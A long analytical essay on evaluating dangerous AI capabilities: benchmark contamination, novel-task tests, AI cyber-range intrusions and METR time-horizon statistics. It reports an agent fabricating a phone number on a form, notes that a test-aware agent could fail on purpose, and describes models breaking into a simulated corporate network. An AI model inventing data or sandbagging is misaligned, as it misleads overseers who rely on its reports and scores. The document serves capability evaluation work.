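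In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to name every file that a repair had changed. The models succeeded on 63–65% of SWE-bench Verified but on only 8–19% of three comparison sets. When they had to name only one correct file, the results were 71–73% and 30–45%. The gap is still large, but part of the wider gap on the stricter task may arise because more of the repairs in the comparison sets involved several files.

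More recent models have also memorized parts of the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

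OpenAI also found a task that GPT-5.2 probably passed because of such knowledge. The hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter, which the bug report did not specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had introduced this parameter around that time. A model without that knowledge could have fixed the reported bug and still failed. Badly designed tests therefore make recall more valuable, because passing them requires information that skill cannot supply. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

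### How much coding models depend on recall

A model may remember a task without needing that memory to solve it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined both whether models remember tasks and whether they need to. To test for recall, they showed models the bug reports piece by piece and had people check whether the models supplied details not yet revealed. For every model, they found evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks.

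They then disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the parts near the bug. They ran each project's tests to check that the rearranged and rewritten code behaved as before and still contained the bug. A model that relied on recognizing the project should do worse on the disguised version.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Average number of actions |
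|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest drop, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. Changing the names caused most of the drop for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Rewording the bug reports had little effect on any model tested with that change.

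The drops are much smaller than the share of tasks on which the models showed signs of recall, so the models could still solve most of these tasks without the familiar names. They mainly had to search longer. In one case, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but made the same repair. It would have failed under a tight limit on actions or tokens, so recall can matter more when testers set such limits.

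To check whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, which the model was unlikely to have seen. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This is useful evidence that the disguise didn't add difficulty, but it is not very strong, because 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had reduced the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and a difference that small could easily disappear by chance.

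The disguise also removes the advantage of two kinds of knowledge. A model might remember the repair for a particular bug, or it might know Django, one of the Python projects, as an experienced programmer does. Only the memorized repair is contamination. Knowing Django helps with any task that involves it, and an attacker's knowledge of widely used software is useful in the same way.

### Public and private tasks at METR

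METR has published only about 15% of the roughly 230 tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, so it can compare public with private tasks. In a March 2026 note, it recalculated the estimates without the public tasks. Most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, and some rose. This is good evidence that contamination had not seriously distorted the estimates in general.

Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its time horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop may not reflect memorization, because almost all of it came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between 0% and 50%.

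Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in its own simple checks. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimization, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at other optimization tasks too. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. Its confidence intervals often range from half the estimate to double it, so a fall of 40% is within the usual uncertainty.

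The public and private tasks were not matched as carefully as GSM8K and GSM1k, and METR had published all of the RE-Bench tasks but few of the others. A difference in performance between the public and private tasks could therefore come from leaks or from the kind of task. METR could distinguish these explanations by writing a few private optimization tasks and testing whether Opus 4.6 did as well on them as on RE-Bench.

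### What recall means for danger

A model that remembers an attack is dangerous to any target the attack works on, just as the lookup table was dangerous to the 90 networks it could break into. If a model passes a test by recall, testers can still conclude that it can do the tested task, but not that it could attack software for which nobody has published a method.

For example, suppose testers run a model on 100 hacking tasks. Solutions to 40 of these are online, and the other 60 are new and private but equally hard. The model solves 36 of the published tasks and 24 of the new ones, so its overall score is 60%. Its success rate on the new tasks is 40%, which suggests that it would have solved about 16 of the published ones without seeing the solutions. It probably solved the other 20 by recalling their solutions.

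| Part of the result | Tasks | Threat it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable: solved without needing a published solution | 40 | Attacks on new targets similar to the test tasks |
| Recalled: solved only because a solution was published | 20 | Attacks on real systems that still have the same published flaws |
| Not solved | 40 | No demonstrated threat, though more attempts might succeed |

Someone who wants to know whether the model can attack a new target should use the 40%. A hospital with outdated software should also worry about the recalled part, because attackers often exploit known flaws in systems that nobody has updated. The split between skill and recall assumes that the published tasks are no easier than the new ones. If they were easier, the model would have solved more of them by skill and fewer by recall.

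The recalled part of a model's ability can still help a novice attacker. An expert could find the same solution with a search engine, but a novice may not know what to search for or how to carry out the instructions, and an agent that can do both removes that difficulty. The same applies to biology, where Bengio and colleagues describe the concern as meaningful help to novices. A novice doesn't need a new scientific discovery, so an accurate recitation of a known procedure could be enough to help. But if something went wrong that the published procedure didn't cover, the novice would need the transferable part of the model's ability.

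Recall tends to raise scores, so failure on tasks with published solutions is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than failure on new tasks. But failure can be misleading if, for example, a developer has removed dangerous biology papers from the training data. The model may then fail only because it lacks certain facts, and an attacker who has the papers could paste them into the prompt. Testers who want to rule out the capability should therefore give the model any documents that an attacker could obtain.

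Recall can also undermine the argument that a new model is safe because it scores below an older one already judged safe. Suppose the older model can solve 40% of the tasks by skill and remembers the answers to 30% of the rest, so it scores 58%. A new model that can solve 50% by skill and remembers nothing scores 50%, so it appears weaker even though it is better at attacking new targets. Developers can avoid this mistake by comparing the two models on tasks that neither has seen.

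The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence that recall doesn't explain every success. OpenAI's agents may have remembered general techniques, as human hackers do, but the flaws they found were new, so there was no published solution to recall.

### Private and renewed tasks

Testers can prevent most recall by keeping their tasks private, but this is hard to do. Zhang and colleagues did not publish GSM1k at first, but to test commercial models they had to send problems to the companies that ran the models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but kept some back in case they did. Testers who publish their tasks can protect them with a password or include a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the tasks and remove them from training data. The string works only if developers look for it and everyone who copies the tasks leaves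 it in.

Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check for flaws, which can be common even in public tests. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. Its questioning method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

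By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks. OpenAI now hopes that experienced software developers will write new tests specifically for AI models. This would help with both problems but cost much more than collecting old bug reports.

A cheaper option is to keep replacing the tasks. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, which automatically turns recent bug reports into new tasks. SWE-rebench, the source of Chen and colleagues' 110 newer tasks, also adds tasks regularly. Testers can then use only tasks newer than a model's training data.

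But few such tasks are available. The September 2025 set that Prathifkumar and colleagues used had only 50. A score of 50% on 50 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%, which is too wide to detect most of the drops that Chen and colleagues found. New tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on the newer tasks, but nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, so we can't attribute the 30-point gap to contamination.

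For hacking tests, an institute could build custom software and plant new flaws in it. This would rule out memorized solutions, but a low score could underestimate the danger, because a real attacker would usually target products that appear extensively in a model's training data. Testers can reduce this problem by planting new flaws in copies of widely used software. The model can then draw on training data about the product, but that data contains no published attack on the new flaws.

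## Performance on unfamiliar tasks

A task built around a newly planted flaw in a well-known product is new in only one respect. People who doubt that success rates are very informative about danger are usually thinking of tasks that differ more deeply from the training data.

### What can be new about a task

The most superficial change is to the names, numbers or wording of a problem the model knows, as in the altered mathematics problems and disguised code projects. A task can also require the model to combine skills it already has in a new way. It can have new rules, which the model must discover before it can plan. Or it can have no known solution, so nobody could have taught the model the answer.

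| What is new | Example in hacking | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | A published flaw on a machine with unfamiliar names | Mass attacks on neglected systems |
| Combination | Familiar products in a network nobody has mapped | Attacks on ordinary companies |
| Rules | In-house control software without public documentation | Attacks on specialised infrastructure |
| Solution | A flaw nobody has found yet | Attacks on well-defended targets |

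A model can be dangerous without handling every kind of unfamiliar task. A criminal group that scans the internet for unpatched servers mainly needs a model that can handle new surfaces. A novice trying to follow a published laboratory procedure mostly needs help with new combinations, such as adapting known steps to the equipment at hand. OpenAI's highest cyber risk level, by contrast, is partly about finding and exploiting "zero-day" flaws (those the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in well-defended systems.

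These kinds of novelty don't form a single scale of difficulty. An open problem in number theory has no known solution, but a model trained on the textbooks already has all the rules. A new puzzle game may be easy to win once the player works out the rules.

Because testers can't search a model's training data, they often rely on very recent tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. We can't attribute the whole gap to novelty. OpenAI rebuilt the test because the old one no longer distinguished between models, so the new flaws may also be harder. But if the flaws were too recent to be in the training data, recall is unlikely to explain much of the 39% score.

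### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He argued that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is a poor guide to how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

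Suppose two programs each win 90% of their games at a new board game, but one needed 10 million practice games to get there and the other needed 20. Despite the equal success rates, the second program would probably recover much faster if someone changed the rules. A behaviourist can accept the amount of practice needed to reach a given success rate as a measure, because we can find it by counting practice games and results without looking inside the program.

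Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the proposal into practice. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but made the puzzles depend on several rules at once. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers wanted to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal, which static puzzles require less.

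An ARC-AGI-3 player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and gets no instructions. It has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels recombine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), which tested an agent on the benchmark, 25 games are public, 55 are for the organisers' own evaluations, and 55 are for a competition. People can solve all the games, which assume only basic notions such as objects and counting.

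The score also depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a person playing for the first time. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more. If an agent completed every level of every game but always took twice as many actions as the person, its success rate would be 100% and its ARC-AGI-3 score 25%. Penalizing extra actions also makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because every probe of a monitored network may set off an alarm.

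In a July 2025 preview of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the best AI system scored 12.58%. When the full version came out, the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described it as the only general test of agents that models had not yet saturated. The benchmark held that status for about six months.

| Model | Standard set-up | With a "provider adapter" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
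| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | No score given |

The September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two changes had a large effect. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the settings on.

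The adapter contains no information about the games, so much of the gap between the two columns comes from models losing track of their own reasoning rather than lacking the ability to succeed. The standard set-up is useful for comparing developers on equal terms, but the higher number is more relevant for assessing danger because an attacker would also turn the settings on.

GPT-6 Astra also seems to have succeeded by working out the rules. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. In the standard set-up, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because the model solved games in fewer actions.

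Agents can also show this ability without a leading company's model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The agent ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. It tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then recorded the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

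However, Chollet's argument about skill also applies to his own tests, since a developer could train a model on thousands of invented grid games. The results show that models quickly learn new games of this type, but not that they can learn any unfamiliar system. The games also have no opponent, and a wrong move has minor consequences. On an industrial controller, a wrong move might shut down the equipment or alert the operators.

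### Tests in real settings

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that this problem affects benchmarks in general, because developers can train for any task that testers can specify precisely enough to grade. Benchmarks also leave out many of the complications of real work, such as unclear instructions. For both reasons, they can overestimate how well a model would do in practice.

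Task-success rates can also underestimate what a model can do. Evaluators can't spend $20,000 on each task in a benchmark of hundreds, so they give models small budgets. An agent may also fail because a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated visitors) or a usage limit stops it and nobody is there to help. Benchmarks usually report average performance, but an early warning depends on the best a model can do with enough resources.

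Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

Their survey covers ten such projects from February 2025 to March 2026, with very uneven results. In one, Claude agents spent two weeks and about $20,000 writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run. It compiled the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a standard set of stress tests. But the programs it produced were less efficient than those from an established compiler with its optimizations switched off, and once the compiler's own code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug often broke something else. In another project, Claude ran a small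 shop at a weekly profit, though people had manipulated it into giving away stock. An earlier Claude model playing Pokémon was stuck in one cave for about 80 hours.

In their own experiment, the researchers asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They wanted to test whether it could handle certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. Writing and submitting a breathing-exercise app took the agent about 45 minutes and cost $25. Apple approved the app ten days later. Checking on the review in the meantime cost about $975, even though the agent cut the hourly cost from $35 to $3 without being asked.

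A pass/fail result would not have shown the problems that came up. People had to step in five times: four because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash, and one because the agent had forgotten where to find login details it had been given. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form when it could have asked for one. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

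The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating it. They reasoned that this matters less when testing a capability than when testing whether a model behaves well, since publishing the app shows that the agent is able to publish one, even if it knows it is being tested. This reasoning holds for successes, but an agent that knows about a test could fail on purpose.

The experiment is better evidence about messy tasks than about unfamiliar ones. Many people publish apps, and instructions are easy to find online, so only the combination of steps was likely to be unfamiliar. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with internet access may look up a solution to the task, and that a handful of runs isn't enough to rank models. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as low as 5%. But even one success shows that the capability exists,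 which can give institutions some time to prepare.

### A network with no planted way in

Testers can't lawfully send an agent to break into a real hospital's network. The closest substitute is a simulated network realistic enough that even its builders don't know a way in. AISI's Zero Energy range comes fairly close to this, and both OpenAI Astra models solved it in every completed run.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. The network has separate sections for general business, system management and research. Its defences include software that detects attacks on individual machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for administrators.

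The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no account on it. They had to take control of the Windows systems in the research section by obtaining the "hash" of the administrator's password, a scrambled form that can often be used in place of the password. AISI gave them this objective and no hints. The models analysed how the network's protocols worked, studied the internals of the operating system, and combined what they had learned from different machines.

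GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's took a median of 42.6 hours. According to Constantin, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra's record is 11 out of 11 instead of 12 out of 12 because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run.

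Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, so a security team would have had most of a day to notice it. A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The range may have been harder than a real target in other ways, because it had no staff to trick and no forgotten old machines, which are among the easier ways into many companies.

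The most important flaw in the test was a router misconfiguration that let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, which weakens the evidence that they could have got in from outside. But real administrators also make this kind of mistake, and the models could exploit it even though nobody had put it there deliberately. AISI would have to fix the router and repeat the test to find out how much the error helped.

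The route was new to the models, but they already knew the components, since Windows networks are among the most thoroughly documented systems in the world. No one could have trained them on a solution to this range, because they solved it the first time AISI tested them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range was not simply easy. The 23 successes show that the two models can reliably break into this network, but it is a sample of one from the family of hardened networks.

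Irregular tested a wider range of targets. Its FrontierCyber suite asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every difficulty level except the highest, where neither model solved any challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The testers' difficulty labels are therefore a poor guide to how often these models succeed, so it is risky to predict success on a new target from how hard it looks to a person.

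### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a ready supply of tasks with no known solution. Mathematicians would almost certainly know if someone had published a proof of a famous conjecture, so a model that proves one is almost certainly not reciting the answer.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 working with the company's internal Claude models.

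The 32% isn't a success rate in the usual sense, because it doesn't account for how many attempts people and models made, and some of the solutions involved a lot of human work. An OpenAI release from October 2026 comes closer to giving one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of these 372 and special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of all the problems it was given. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

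The model solved 90 open problems from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, but testers who required a 50% success rate would not credit it with the ability to solve open problems. A success rate on new tasks means little unless we know how often skilled people succeed at them.

Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, so most of the models' results did not come from searching through huge numbers of cases for a counterexample. djbinder found a similar share among AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly below the share in human work from the past decade.

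A more serious objection is that the proofs may combine existing techniques without adding any fundamentally new idea. ARC Prize is planning a fourth version of its test for early 2027, aimed at what the organisers, according to Faisal, call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Whether AI can create new ideas is an open question about intelligence, but it matters less for danger, because an attack that combines known techniques in a way the defenders didn't expect can do as much damage as one based on a new idea.

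It is less clear how far success in mathematics carries over to other fields. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, regards the mathematical results as major progress but knew of no direct practical uses for them yet. A mathematician can state the whole problem on paper, a computer can check many of the proofs, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Hacking shares some of these conditions, because an attacker often finds out quickly whether an exploit works. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to wait for slow and unreliable laboratory results, so success in mathematics is much weaker evidence about that threat.

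GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The two tasks may have had very different computing budgets, but solving one kind of new problem evidently didn't guarantee success at another.

### How long new tasks stay new

Together, the proofs, the games and Zero Energy answer much of the objection that models succeed only on tasks like those in their training data. This evidence came from success rates, so the objection was largely to the choice of tasks, not to counting successes. But testers have to keep finding new tasks, because tasks don't stay new for long.

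AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to remain difficult for much longer. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the annual competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. A mathematical problem can no longer serve as an unfamiliar task for any model once someone publishes the proof. Even describing a test in public makes it less useful, because later models may encounter the description, and Kapoor and colleagues expected future agents to come across accounts of their app experiment.

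Real software provides a steady supply of undiscovered flaws, so testers of hacking ability don't have to invent tasks. But a responsible tester has to report each flaw so that the maker can repair it, and the flaw can then no longer serve as an unfamiliar task. Until users receive the repair, an attack developed in the test also works on real systems.

New tasks are also better for showing that a model has a capability than for showing that it lacks one. OpenAI's model produced no published result on about 91% of the open problems, but mathematicians hadn't solved them either, so this is almost no evidence about the model's limits. A failure is informative only if competent people can do the task under similar conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 organisers established this by testing their games on people. Doing the same for a hardened network would mean paying expert hackers to attack it, perhaps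 for weeks, before any model had tried.

Testers can still learn from a task after models have solved it. Both Astra models have succeeded on every attempt at Zero Energy, so its success rate no longer distinguishes them. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost $168 instead of $429.

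## Time horizons as a measure of long tasks

METR's time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. The time a model spends on the task is a poor guide to difficulty, because agents usually work several times faster than people. The usual horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but METR also estimates horizons for an 80% success rate.

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. They put the 50% horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Most people can picture a two-hour job more easily than a score of 60% on a coding benchmark. A horizon could also help in judging danger, since a serious attack is usually a long task. AISI's estimate that a person would need 20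 hours to complete The Last Ones is on the same scale.

A task counts as long only if its hours belong to one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be divided among a thousand people. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. But a long task doesn't necessarily require planning many steps ahead.

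### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time each task, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in 2, 3 and 9 hours, the ordinary average is 4.7 hours, but the geometric mean (the cube root of 2 × 3 × 9) is 3.8 hours, because the slowest time affects it less.

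METR then prepares the model, choosing its tools and prompts on a small separate set of tasks, and runs it six times on each task in the main set. Staff check the runs for cheating and for token budgets that ran out too early. METR now has a length t and a number of successes for every task, and fits this curve to them:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log2(t).

Here p is the chance of success, and p/(1 − p) is the odds, which are 1 when p is 50% and 4 when p is 80%. Each time the task length doubles, log2(t) rises by one, so the logarithm of the odds falls by β. A more capable model has a higher α, and a model whose success rate falls more sharply as tasks get longer has a higher β.

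Suppose the fit gives α = 2 and β = 0.6, with t in hours. At 50% success, the log-odds are 0, so log2(t) = 2/0.6 = 3.3 and the horizon is about 10 hours. At 80% success, the log-odds are 1.39, so log2(t) = (2 − 1.39)/0.6 = 1.0 and the horizon is about 2 hours.

Both horizons come from the same two numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In a list of limitations that METR published in January 2026, one of the study's main authors points out that the estimated 80% horizon can go down when a model gets better at very long tasks, because the fitted line becomes less steep.

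A 50% horizon also doesn't measure how consistently a model performs when it repeats a task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker would therefore gain much less from many attempts than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

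*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) measured this effect across METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted curve were correct.

### How precise the hours are

METR's January list gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author says the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Later that month, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and the upper limit of the model's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

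Long tasks are the main difficulty in measuring time horizons. The larger set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people successfully completing five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

By then the best models were already close to that limit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the leading time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that the forecast was much too cautious. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate was too imprecise to show how much progress there had been.

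The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

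This makes sense, because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the hardest tasks to the strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. A steady growth rate is also little help in deciding whether a particular model has passed a fixed limit of, say, 40 hours, because an error of a factor of 2.3 could mean the difference between 17 hours and 40.

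### A constant chance of failure

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain why it falls. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Its chance of getting through then halves over every stretch of a certain length, much as a radioactive substance decays. If that length is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

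p = 2^(−t/h).

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. To find the horizon for another success rate, we rearrange the formula:

t = h × log2(1/p).

On this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours (10 × log2(1/0.8), or 10 × 0.322) and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes (10 × log2(1/0.99), or 10 × 0.0145 hours). Someone who needs the agent to succeed almost every time can therefore give it only very short tasks, even if it often completes tasks that would take a person more than a working day.

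With the same 10-hour horizon and β = 0.6, METR's curve gives shorter horizons at high reliability, about 2 hours at 80% and 3 minutes at 99%. It predicts higher success rates on very long tasks.

| Length of task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 88% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 12% |

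The last row matters most for ruling out a danger. Suppose an attack would take an expert 100 hours and the attacker can make ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% with a constant failure rate and 72% on METR's curve. The 72% figure is too high if a model tends to fail the same tasks every time. Testers who have only run tasks of up to 10 hours could find that both curves fit their data reasonably well and still not know which estimate to believe.

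Real agents may depart from a constant failure rate for two reasons. They can notice and correct mistakes, and longer tasks give them more opportunities to do so. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on half of all tasks and 1 hour on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each kind. Its overall success rate is 42% on 10-hour tasks and 25% on 40-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same failure rate, an agent that succeeded on 42% of 10-hour tasks would succeed on only 3% of 40-hour tasks. Ord's explanation could therefore hold for each kind of task even if overall success falls more slowly than a single constant failure rate predicts, and testers would need to analyse the kinds separately to find out.

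Horizons at very high reliability are just as hard to check. METR's January list estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If set-up mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The 9 minutes in the example therefore follows from an assumption that nobody has been able to test directly.

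### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

On METR's well-known graph, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, from October 2026, suggests that the first was much easier. They used METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and replaced the straight line in its formula with a flexible curve f, the same for all the models:

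log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log2(t)).

The function f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. It can rise quickly or slowly but never fall. In a fuller version of the analysis, individual tasks can be harder or easier than f predicts, and so can groups of related tasks.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly more difficult for these AI models than one that takes 2 minutes. To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the curves to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. Both of their versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because they better predicted results for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

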